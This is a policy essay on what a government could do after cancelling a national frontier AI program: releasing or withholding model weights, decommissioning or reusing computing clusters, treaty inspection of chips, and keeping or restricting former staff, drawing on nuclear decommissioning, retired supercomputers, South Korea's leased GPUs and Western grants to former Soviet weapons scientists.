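Japan ended a national AI program by giving away its results. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982 to build machines that could reason from large stores of knowledge, and spent more than 50 billion yen on it over about ten years. The project produced working parallel computers and a good deal of software, but not the leap in machine intelligence that its early publicity led people to expect. The main project ran to completion in 1992, and the project's research institute then released the software free for anyone to copy, change and pass on. A smaller follow-up project ran until 1995.

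Few people outside the project used the software. Researchers had written much of it for special machines that few others owned, and part of the follow-up work was to make it run on ordinary computers. Releasing it was a sensible way to preserve publicly funded research and carried almost no risk, which would not be true of releasing a frontier model that runs on chips anyone can rent.

Releasing the weights publicly has some advantages for a cancelled AI program. Taxpayers get something for their money, and researchers everywhere can study the model and look for its faults. No state keeps the model for itself, so rivals have less reason to fear a secret advantage. The government also no longer needs to prove that it has deleted every copy.

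Some of the advantage would remain, though. A state with a million chips can run far more copies of a public model than a state with a thousand, and can improve it faster. The original program would also still have its staff and its unpublished methods.

The case against release is that it can't be undone. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If researchers discovered a new danger a month later, the government could publish a warning but could not correct the copies people had already downloaded. Criminals would also have the model and could remove its safeguards with the methods described above.

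If the program's model is no more capable than the best open models, releasing it adds little danger. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, so a government could withhold a disappointing model for a year or two and publish it once open models had caught up. This would not work under an international halt, because open models would stop improving and the withheld model would stay ahead of them.

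If a government cancelled its program because it feared the model, it should not release the weights, even after unlearning. It should be nearly as reluctant to send them to a friendly agency or an ally, since either could lose them. If somebody has a strong case for using the model, the government can let them send requests to a machine it controls, and switch that machine off when the work is done.

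## What would become of the computing clusters?

No government has yet had to close a frontier AI cluster for fear of what it might be used to train next. Governments have closed many nuclear sites, which show what it costs to dismantle a large facility that nobody planned to dismantle. They also routinely retire supercomputers, which are much more like AI clusters, but agencies retired those machines because they were old, and no rival worried that someone might switch them back on.

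### How nuclear sites close

The owner of a nuclear plant first shuts it for good and removes the fuel, which in a power reactor holds nearly all of the radioactivity. Workers then drain the pipes, survey what remains, clean or cut up the contaminated equipment and pack it as waste. The regulator releases the site after a final survey. In the United States, anyone may use a former reactor site for any purpose if the remaining contamination would give a person no more than 0.25 millisieverts a year, about a twelfth of what the average American receives from natural sources.

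An owner that dismantles a nuclear plant immediately can use staff who know it and does not leave the bill to a later generation, but waiting reduces the radiation. Cobalt-60, one of the main hazards in reactor steel, loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, so about 1/700 remains after 50 years. Owners of American power reactors may take up to 60 years to complete decommissioning.

Entombment means sealing a nuclear plant in concrete where it stands. The US Department of Energy did this to two plutonium reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, in 2011. The IAEA accepts entombment only in exceptional cases, such as after a severe accident.

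Weapons sites have been especially slow and expensive to clean up. The K-25 site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for American weapons and later for power stations, and stopped in 1985. Workers finished demolishing its main building, which was about a mile long, in 2013. They cleared the last major structures in 2020 but still had to deal with the groundwater. Congress did not create a fund for cleaning up K-25 and two sister plants until 1992, seven years after K-25 stopped. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that cleaning up the three plants would cost at least $25 billion more than the fund held.

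Sellafield, in north-west England, made plutonium for British weapons and later reprocessed used reactor fuel. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2024 that the clean-up would last until 2125 and cost an estimated £136 billion, nearly 19% more in real terms than the 2019 estimate. The work is difficult partly because engineers built the early waste stores without working out how to empty them.

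Nuclear regulators now require plans and money in advance. Under IAEA safety standards, an operator submits a first decommissioning plan when it applies for its licence. American reactor owners must show that they will have the money, usually by paying into a trust fund. Since 2008, British law has required the developer of a new nuclear power station to have an approved and funded decommissioning program before construction starts.

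K-25 and the oldest parts of Sellafield predate these rules, and their builders were in a hurry to make weapons. A government racing its rivals to build the most capable AI would probably be in a similar hurry, and would be tempted to put off planning for closure.

### What remains at a data centre

A data centre has little or no long-lived contamination. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a few miles from K-25, was once the fastest in the world and filled 200 cabinets. *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020), by the laboratory's computing facility (OLCF), describes its removal. An outside firm spent three days draining over 10,000 pounds of refrigerant. After workers had cut the power, pipes and cables, eight people took 23 days to load 430,000 pounds of equipment for a recycling plant in Dallas.

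A logistics manager at Cray, which built the Titan supercomputer, said that recycling a larger machine was "really just a scaling exercise". Titan had 18,688 GPUs, the type of chip that most AI programs use. At the same rate per chip, 50 people could clear a cluster of 100,000 in about 20 working days. Newer racks are heavier and mostly liquid-cooled, so the work might take two or three times as long, but it would still take only months. The government would not need to save for decades to pay for it.

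The data needs more attention. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory retired Sierra, a supercomputer it had used for nuclear weapons work, *LC User Meeting* (Gonsiorowski, 2025) gave users 20 days' notice that the file systems would close and urged them to "Move your data asap!" That instruction is sensible for scientists who need their results, but at a cancelled AI program it could produce hundreds of new copies of the weights in three weeks, so managers would have to suspend the usual procedure before anyone announced the closure.

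Laboratories often destroy drives even when the data is not secret. Oak Ridge shredded more than 32,000 drives from its Alpine storage system because the files on them belonged to its users, although none of the data was classified (OLCF, *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System*, 2024). It kept the money from the scrap metal. Drives that had held model weights would need the more thorough methods that NIST recommends for sensitive data.

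Power contracts can outlast the program. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission approved terms requiring the utility AEP Ohio's large new data centre customers to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they have booked, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Customers that pull out owe a fee. These rules resemble the nuclear funding rules, since the customer accepts the cost of leaving before the utility builds anything. A government that signed such a contract and then cancelled its program would keep paying for unused electricity unless it found another use for the site.

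The town near a data centre may also depend on it, though less than the area around Sellafield depends on that site, which employs some 11,000 people. Data centres employ few people once they are running, so the local losses would be mostly tax revenue and the utility's return on power lines built for one customer.

The building remains useful. Oak Ridge began refitting Titan's hall for its next machine, Frontier, with new wiring, cooling pipes and a stronger floor. It expected to finish in the spring of 2021, about 20 months after Titan's shutdown. An AI program that scrapped its chips but kept a hall wired and cooled for them could skip much of that work if it started again. Inspectors should therefore monitor the empty hall as well as the chips.

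### Roadrunner and Cheyenne

Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, cost $120 million and in 2008 became the first computer to perform more than a million billion calculations per second. The laboratory switched it off in 2013, as planned. According to HPCwire's *Revelations on Roadrunner's Retirement* (2013), Los Alamos decided how long to run the machine when buying it, taking account of maintenance, electricity and suppliers' contracts. Nuclear regulators ask reactor owners for roughly the same kind of advance planning. By the time Roadrunner closed, IBM's support contract had expired and IBM no longer made the machine's main chip, so spare parts would have been hard to find.

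Ars Technica's *Once the world's fastest supercomputer, Roadrunner will literally be destroyed* (2013) reported a spokesman's statement that most of the supercomputer's hardware would be shredded because it had done classified work for years. Researchers first had about a month to run experiments on it. Ars Technica asked whether the laboratory could destroy only the memory and storage and keep the processors, but suggested that the design might make this infeasible.

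Cerrillos, a smaller machine of the same design, did unclassified work, so Los Alamos was able to lend 448 of its computers to Carnegie Mellon University for at least two years, for teaching and research (Carnegie Mellon University's *New Computing Cluster at Carnegie Mellon Traces Lineage to Los Alamos' Roadrunner* (2014)). The university did not ask for the specialised IBM chips because a larger number of ordinary processors suited its purposes better, and it bought its own disks.

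Clusters reused in this way normally get new disks. The New Mexico Consortium runs a scheme that passes old government supercomputers to researchers. Andree Jacobson of the consortium told GCN (2016) that the scheme could never accept drives or flash memory, but could take processors, working memory and circuit boards. Even these were usually shredded unless somebody influential argued for keeping them.

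An AI program could likewise burn its drives and reuse its chips, because working memory generally loses the weights when the power goes off. This would protect the weights about as well as destroying all the hardware. Officials would still want engineers to check each server for small flash chips and forgotten drives before it left the site.

Cheyenne, a weather and climate supercomputer in Wyoming, ran until the end of 2023. It had water leaks, and the US government auctioned it in 2024 to one of 27 bidders for $480,085. *47-Ton Cheyenne Supercomputer Sold To Mystery Buyer For $480,000* (Cowboy State Daily, 2024) explains that the buyer, whom the government did not name, had to hire professional movers for the 47-ton machine.

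Cheyenne's original price is unknown, but DatacenterDynamics' *Cheyenne supercomputer sold at auction for $480,000* gives an estimate of $25–35 million for its predecessor. If Cheyenne cost about the same, it sold for less than 2% of its original price. Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid* reports that Cheyenne's processors sold second-hand for around $50 each, so all 8,064 were worth about $403,000, or 84% of the winning bid. The buyer was probably paying for parts. In *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars*, heise online expected that the machine would never run again.

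Titan was broken up, though it was still the twelfth most powerful computer in the world when it closed. Few institutions could have afforded to run its three cooling systems and supply its 4–6 megawatts of electricity. The recycler shredded most of the processors and sold the gold and platinum in them to refiners for a small profit. Only the memory was sold for reuse, though Cray sent some of the GPUs to another of its machines as spares. OLCF's data centre manager said that breaking Titan into pieces made it worthless "because it was only good for its speed as a whole."

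These sales are a poor guide to what an AI cluster would sell for. Roadrunner had run for five years, and Titan and Cheyenne for seven, whereas a cancelled AI program's chips might be only a year old and of a standard type that many companies want. Pieces of an AI cluster also keep their value, because one server can run a model by itself. This makes an AI cluster easier to sell than Titan, but also riskier to sell.

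### Chips on loan in South Korea

South Korea has had to decide what to do with chips after ending support for particular AI teams, though it has not cancelled the whole program. Its Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition to build national foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The ministry chose five teams in 2025 and expects to be down to two in early 2027.

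Naver Cloud and NC AI were the first companies eliminated, in January 2026 (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). State-supported GPUs had gone first to Upstage, NC AI and LG (Inven Global, *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*), so NC AI was probably the only one of the two eliminated companies with GPUs to return.

The ministry wanted a fourth team to join the three that remained, but it did not make the three wait. A vice minister explained that the GPUs were leased and would sit idle in the meantime, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review* reports that the fourth team would also get GPUs and data.

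The newcomer, Motif, was eliminated in August. The government then said it would raise each surviving team's allocation from 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips to about 1,000 (Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026)). If all four teams had 768 chips, the total was 3,072; three teams with 1,000 each would have 3,000. The survivors therefore appear to have received roughly what Motif gave up, although the ministry has given only chip counts and has not said where particular machines went.

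Motif received no special compensation, but the vice minister said it could apply to other government programs like anyone else (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). Naver Cloud had already shown interest in doing so. In September, within eight months of the company leaving one national AI project, its consortium won a separate state project to build a cybersecurity model (The Korea Times, 2026). The project also comes with GPU support (Jang, 2026).

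Before the first round, companies worried that the eliminated teams' work would go to waste, and the government promised to discuss how to use it (Asia Business Daily's *‘After Elimination’ Becomes a Key Topic in the AI Survival Race*). The case shows how quickly a government can move leased chips when several teams are waiting for them and nobody is trying to get rid of a capability.

Leasing also limits what a government loses by cancelling. Seoul Shinmun reports that leasing 1,000 of the chips for six months costs about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million), or 40 million won per chip. The state is also buying 13,000 GPUs for 1.46 trillion won, or about 112 million won each, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. The purchase price of one GPU would pay for about 17 months of leasing. The comparison is rough because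 the purchase may include other types of chip and the lease probably covers running costs. Still, a government that thinks it may cancel within a year or so should prefer to lease.

The disadvantage of leasing is that the leasing company decides who gets the chips next. It also owns the drives, so the original contract would need to give the government the right to inspect and destroy them.

### What a government could do with the chips

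The table compares the main options for a cluster the government owns. The times are rough estimates.

| Option | Cost to the government | Time to reverse | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off under inspection | Lost use, falling value and continuing power contracts | Hours or days | That the chips are there and have no power |
| Store elsewhere | The same, plus removal and guards | Weeks or months | Serial numbers and seals |
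| Reassign to science or inference | Running costs, set against useful work or income | Hours, unless monitors intervene | Where the chips are, but not easily what they are doing |
| Sell | Loss of control, in return for the sale price | Depends on the buyer | Very little after delivery |
| Destroy | The whole resale value | As long as it takes to buy and install new chips | The destruction, if inspectors attend |

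Switching the clusters off is the easiest option to check. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses around 140 megawatts, including cooling, and inspectors could read the meter, seal the switchgear and confirm that the racks were cold. They would need to stay or leave cameras behind, because the operator could restore power as soon as they left.

Storage gives more warning of an attempt to resume frontier training. Staff could store the chips separately from the high-speed network equipment that connects them, perhaps under a different guard. The chips could still run models in small groups, but somebody would have to bring the chips and network equipment back together and rewire them to train a frontier model. Removing the Titan supercomputer took weeks, and reassembling a machine takes longer than dismantling it.

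Reassigning the cluster to science would not be simple, because AI chips work fastest with low-precision numbers, while weather and physics simulations often need high precision. Scientists may also have to rewrite their programs. Los Alamos had this trouble with the unusual chips in its Roadrunner supercomputer and moved its work to a machine that was easier to program. Running existing AI models for hospitals or government offices would suit the hardware better, but those users would object when the government wanted to switch it off. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI among the developments that could make later restraint difficult.

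The US government normally sells its surplus equipment. According to GCN, other federal agencies usually get first choice, followed by state and local governments and then the public. A buyer who wanted a working supercomputer might pay the manufacturer up to $400,000 to move it. This procedure works well for a weather supercomputer, but it could lead to a cluster from a dangerous AI program being auctioned to a buyer unknown to rival governments.

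The size of the lots would matter too. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues does not require groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer to be kept in monitored facilities. A government that sold 100,000 H100s in lots of 16 would create 6,250 clusters that nobody had to monitor, each perhaps able to run a stolen model. If methods for training across distant machines improved, buyers might also be able to combine their clusters.

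A state that wants rivals to believe it has destroyed a cluster should destroy it on site. Titan's parts travelled nearly 1,000 miles in 15 trucks to a company that uses confidential methods. That was fine for recycling, but it would not convince a rival, because somebody could divert a truck or swap the chips for older ones. Inspectors could guard against this by recording serial numbers while the cluster was still running and watching each chip go into the shredder. They would then know that those chips were gone, but not whether the state had others.

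### Keeping the chips in use under inspection

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would let existing chips stay in use. Members would find the chips in their territory, gather them in monitored sites and allow approved uses, such as running existing AI models. A cancelled program's cluster would be easy to include, since its location would be known and inspectors could go there.

Finding the rest of the chips would be harder. The proposal combines sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary registration would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They also argue that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. If a country had five million chips and registered 98% of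 them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run.

Barnett adds that governments expecting such a treaty might stockpile chips beforehand, and might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. However, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and very few factories make the most advanced chips. He therefore expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than old ones.

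Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant controls on the chips will later show whether they are training a model or running one, so that fewer inspections are needed. Until then, occasional visits would not be enough. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If each of 100,000 H100s managed 400 trillion operations per second in practice, the cluster would reach that limit in

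*10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 25,000 seconds*

which is about seven hours. Staff could break the limit overnight between two monthly inspections. A run a thousand times larger would take about 290 days, which gives monitors a much better chance of noticing and other states time to respond.

The main objection to Scher and colleagues' plan, which they raise themselves, is that a country that decides to break the treaty might use the existing chips to build dangerous AI before anyone can stop it. If members dismantled those chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version because they think it better balances safety with what governments might accept, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough.

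This optimism depends on the treaty coming early. Once a program has produced a dangerous model, inspectors must also stop anyone from running it on a small cluster. A government that cancelled its program because it feared the model could not safely give the cluster to another ministry on the condition that it not be used for more training.

### The case for dismantling

Dismantling a cluster requires less trust over time than monitoring it. Inspectors can leave once the last chip is destroyed, but they would have to stay for as long as a monitored cluster exists. They also don't need to see what the chips are running, which might expose secrets about the owner's work. A later government can't quietly reverse the decision, because it would have to order many chips and find a facility to run them.

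However, the decade-long delay in the proposal depends on dismantling the chip industry as well as the clusters. If the factories keep running, a rich state can replace its cluster in the time it takes to buy, deliver and install new chips. The delay is even shorter if the program was only one of many large users of chips in the country. If a government shredded its own 100,000 chips while private companies in the country kept a million, it would lose several billion dollars but could regain the capacity by commandeering or renting theirs.

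Dismantling a cluster makes most sense for a state whose program owned most of its advanced chips, or as part of an agreement that also covers companies. Monitoring chip factories' sales might then achieve much of what dismantling the factories would. A state that had scrapped its cluster could not easily replace it without a large order, and the few companies that make these chips would know who had placed it. Monitoring would fail if the state had a hidden stockpile or could smuggle chips in.

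Delaying a decision is also riskier for a cluster than for a reactor. A closed reactor becomes less radioactive each year, whereas a stored cluster loses value but can become more dangerous if research continues. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, then after two years in storage 100,000 chips could train a model that would have needed 900,000 when the cluster was shut down.

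### How fast the chips lose value

Companies disagree about how long AI hardware lasts. From the start of 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that the big technology companies were overstating the life of chips that Nvidia replaces with better ones every two or three years. These are accounting estimates and an investor's opinion, not resale prices.

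Rental prices are more direct evidence. In June 2025 Amazon cut rental prices for some Nvidia machines, including those with H100s, by up to 45%. The H100 was then less than three years old. But a chip can still be well worth running after its rental price has halved.

At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 100,000 would have cost roughly $3.1 billion. It would lose about $520 million in value a year if it depreciated evenly over six years, or just over $1 billion a year if it did so over three. A government that kept the cluster in a warehouse for two years while officials debated what to do with it would lose between $1 billion and $2.1 billion, not including the cost of security.

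The same chips could earn about $1.75 billion a year if customers rented all of them all the time at $2 per chip per hour. Electricity for 140 megawatts would cost about $86 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. Even at 50 cents per chip per hour, the income would be around $438 million, about five times the electricity bill, though staff, repairs and idle time would reduce the surplus. The economic case for reuse is therefore strong while the chips are fairly new, and much stronger than one would guess from the prices of Titan's and Cheyenne's remains.

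A government that cancelled its program to save money should probably reuse or sell the chips quickly. For a government that cancelled because it feared the next model, $3 billion is not a large price for removing the means to train it, provided that other large clusters in the country are also under control. Until it decides, either government can switch the cluster off under inspection, which takes a day and can be undone later. It should also set a deadline for the final decision, because each day of waiting costs $1.4 million to $2.9 million at these rates.

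## What would become of the staff and what they know?

Staff can resign while officials are still deciding what to do with the cluster they used. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, but an unpublished method that halves the cost of training may come down to a few sentences, which the engineer who found it will probably remember for years. Other skills belong to a team more than to any one member, and some fade without practice. A government therefore has to decide whether to keep the team together, where officials can watch its members, or let it break up.

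Most of the evidence on this comes from nuclear weapons programs. Sociologists have studied how much of the knowledge needed to make the bombs has been written down, and Western governments spent over 20 years paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do other work.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, contrary to the usual view that this is impossible because the physics is in every university library. Weapons designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which they pick up by working beside people who already have it. If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, a state that wanted the weapons back would have the old drawings but nobody who had ever used them, and it would have to reinvent much of the work.

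The first evidence in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plans for the laboratory were for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

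The physicists had understood the nuclear physics fairly well, but not how hard it would be to make a bomb. Plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple gun design, so they had to crush a ball of it with explosives. Staff had to learn to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles and to set off the whole shell at almost the same instant.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield was "pretty good". Experienced designers knew which results to trust. A newcomer took about five years to become useful, and one interviewee counted only about 50 good designers in the United States in the late 1980s. Another had tried and failed to put all this knowledge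 into a secret textbook.

The spread of nuclear weapons also suggests that designs and equipment are not enough without skilled people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists needed about four years to build one. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan took several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and other specialised equipment from Western companies, but after about 15 years of work it still had no bomb in 1991. An Israeli air raid wrecked its reactor in 1981, but a shortage of skilled people also held it back.

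This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress judgement that could be learned only from tests, though the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that such judgement was important. Nearly every new nuclear state also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so the length of its program doesn't show how long the design took.

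### How much delay would lost skill cause?

A state that started again would know that the task was possible, which the first bomb-makers did not. It could recruit people from nuclear power stations or from industries that use shaped explosions. It might settle for a cruder weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that anyone with the nuclear material could make part of a bomb from two kitchen mixing bowls. He later co-wrote a more cautious assessment that stressed the need for people with practical experience.

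An American experiment in the 1960s counts more directly against MacKenzie and Spinardi. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* explains that the laboratory chose them because they knew nothing about the subject. They succeeded, which suggests that a basic design doesn't require a long apprenticeship. They never had to build the bomb, so the experiment didn't test whether they could have cast the metal or moulded the explosives.

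When Livermore opened in 1952, it had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower holding the device. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), cites this case to argue that explicit knowledge is not enough, though he notes that the designers were also trying new materials and methods. He concludes that a program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop. The delay gives other states time to notice and respond.

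This is the most defensible version of the argument, and in it the loss of skill is one safeguard among several. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions.

For AI the delay would probably be shorter. Nuclear tests were rare and expensive, and the explosion destroyed most of the instruments. An AI researcher can try an idea on a small model and see the result the same day, so people can relearn much of the craft quickly. Keeping 100,000 chips working together for months may be the exception, because nobody can practise it on a small cluster. Few people have this skill, and it would probably fade first.

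The larger difference is that MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined everyone stopping work. When one government cancels its program, work stops in one organisation, but companies and other states carry on and train new people. Only a worldwide halt lasting decades would come close to their scenario.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons scientists lost much of their pay, and many lost their jobs. Western governments feared that they would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A sister centre in Kyiv did the same.

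Scientists applied through their institutes, and their national government had to approve the proposal and certify their weapons experience. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit for the US Senate, describes how American reviewers then considered the proposal's scientific merit and whether the results could help a weapons program. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They generally rejected teams in which fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons scientists.

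The centres sent the grants straight to the scientists' personal bank accounts. A senior scientist received $20–22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. Projects included work on cancer drugs, reactor safety and environmental clean-up.

In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects. GAO cites estimates of 30,000 to 75,000 such scientists across the former Soviet Union, so the projects involved between 9% and 22% of them that year. Three-quarters of the participants spent four and a half months or less on the projects, and auditors had no right to ask what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the Americans had no access to their scientists.

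According to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*, more than 76,000 scientists had received $569.4 million in grants by December 2017, or about $7,500 each. Many were probably not senior weapons scientists, since project teams also included junior staff and technicians.

It is hard to know whether the money stopped anyone from selling weapons skills, because people who do so rarely admit it. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber instead asked 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes whether they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Half of the scientists had received Western grants.

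About a fifth said they would. In a lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball put the share at 21% overall, 12% among people with Western grants and 25% among those without. Two equal groups at those rates would average 18.5%, so the numbers are best read as approximate. Scientists who had done weapons research were as willing to go as the others.

Ball said the results showed that the programs worked. That is plausible, but the grants were not awarded at random, and scientists who won them may already have had Western contacts and less interest in working in Iran. Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go, according to the abstract of Ball and Gerber's conference paper, so the ability to win funding can't by itself explain the effect. The survey also left out the institutes of the atomic energy ministry, which refused access, and its money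 came from the State Department's program for supporting the ISTC. Above all, scientists who said they would consider a job in North Korea might not have taken one.

The grants may also have helped preserve the institutes that had built the weapons. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits 1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* cites American investigators who found that aid had helped these institutes recruit younger scientists and keep important staff. In 2007, laboratory officials told auditors studying similar Energy Department programs that the staff they had kept might otherwise have moved to the West, with little danger of their going to hostile states. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought that supporting weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the ISTC achieved. Matthew Bunn of Harvard called the ISTC a lifeline in the 1990s for people who might otherwise have become desperate.

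Both could be right about different periods. The money was most useful when salaries had collapsed, and less useful once Russia could pay its own scientists. Russia announced in 2010 that it was leaving the ISTC, which moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. A government that pays former AI staff should decide in advance when the payments will end, and check that they aren't sustaining the organisation it meant to close.

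### Iraq after 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq left most of the country's weapons scientists without work in April 2003, but the State Department did not announce a program to employ them until December. By then looters had stripped many of their workplaces. American forces had also detained several senior scientists, including the biologist Rihab Taha, whom they held until December 2005, and these detentions gave others a reason to hide.

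Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on centrifuges for enriching uranium, buried drawings and key parts in his garden after the 1991 war. He gave them to American officials in June 2003. If he had instead sold them abroad and gone with them, the buyer would have had both the drawings and a person who knew how to use them, a combination that MacKenzie and Spinardi think a restarted program would lack.

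Money for redirecting scientists does not always reach them, even when it arrives in time. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that 97% of the money an Energy Department program spent on projects in Libya through May 2007 went to management and oversight at the department's American laboratories, against a legal limit of 35%.

### Why AI staff would be harder to keep

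Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, which is no more than the number of senior Soviet weapons scientists. A single national program would employ only some of them, so a government could probably identify and contact all those who had worked on its program.

Keeping the AI program's staff would be harder. A Soviet physicist accepted $20 a day because the institute could barely pay its staff, but a researcher leaving a national AI program could choose among some of the world's richest companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies sometimes hire whole teams. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including two of its founders.

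A company that hires the whole team gains more than several companies would by hiring its members separately. The nuclear designers described their judgement as shared, with senior staff checking junior colleagues' work and rejecting most proposals. A company that hires one former member gets part of that experience, but one that hires 50 may get nearly all of it.

If the government cancelled the program to save money, it isn't a problem for staff to take their knowledge elsewhere. They can take better jobs, and the country keeps the benefit of their training. If the government cancelled the program because it feared what the staff were building, they may build it again for a private company within a year or two. Limits on former staff would then achieve little unless the government also limited what companies could do.

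### Pay, new work and secrecy

Retention pay is the gentlest way to keep staff from leaving. Paying 1,000 people an average of $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, roughly what a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose in value annually if it lasted three years. Some staff would still leave for higher pay or because they were bored without work.

Paying staff does little to restrict their civil liberties as long as they can refuse the money. But a government could be tempted to use it to buy the silence of staff who know embarrassing things about its program. It emerged in 2024 that OpenAI had done something similar. It had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after public criticism.

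Useful work should keep staff better than pay alone. Engineers who have managed large training runs would know how someone might hide one, so they would make good inspectors if the program became a body for enforcing a halt. Others could study how to make models safer. The ISTC's experience suggests that such work should be full time, since people employed for only a few months a year have plenty of time to work for someone else.

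Moving the staff into safety research has a drawback. The work often requires training models and running experiments on them, so it keeps the staff's skills fresh and may produce better training methods. Checking other states' compliance should worry a rival less because it needs fewer chips, though the staff who did it would learn what inspectors are likely to miss. Either kind of work should be voluntary, because ordering civilians to do it would amount to conscription and unwilling inspectors would probably do the job badly.

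Secrecy duties apply to the knowledge itself. American law already treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The law has not always kept such information secret. In 1979 the Energy Department went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article of conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the attempt failed, drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses.

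Algorithmic secrets would be harder to protect, because many laboratories are working on the same problems. If a former employee's new company starts using one of the program's methods, it may be impossible to tell whether that person passed it on or a colleague found it independently. The research limits that Scher and colleagues propose go beyond secrecy to cover work that could undermine verification of a treaty, such as a method for training a large model on many small, scattered clusters.

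Rules like these restrict scientific publication and can stop people from warning the public. An engineer who knows that officials kept an undeclared copy of the weights must be able to report it. The law would need to protect disclosures to named legislators, judges or treaty inspectors, who would need authority to see secret material.

### Limits on work and travel

A government could also bar former staff from certain jobs for a time. Employers already do this in some places, though California does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year while still paying them.

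Keeping a secret from a rival for a year is useful when methods are improving quickly, because newer ones may have overtaken it by the time the rival learns it. Under an international halt, progress would slow or stop, so old secrets would keep their value and a ban on staff working in their field might have to last for decades. A government that took away a person's profession in this way should at least pay for retraining and allow appeals to an independent court.

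Governments can also limit whom their citizens help abroad. In October 2022 the United States required Americans to obtain a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories. The rule applied to Americans wherever they lived, and some engineers had to choose between quitting their jobs and breaking the law.

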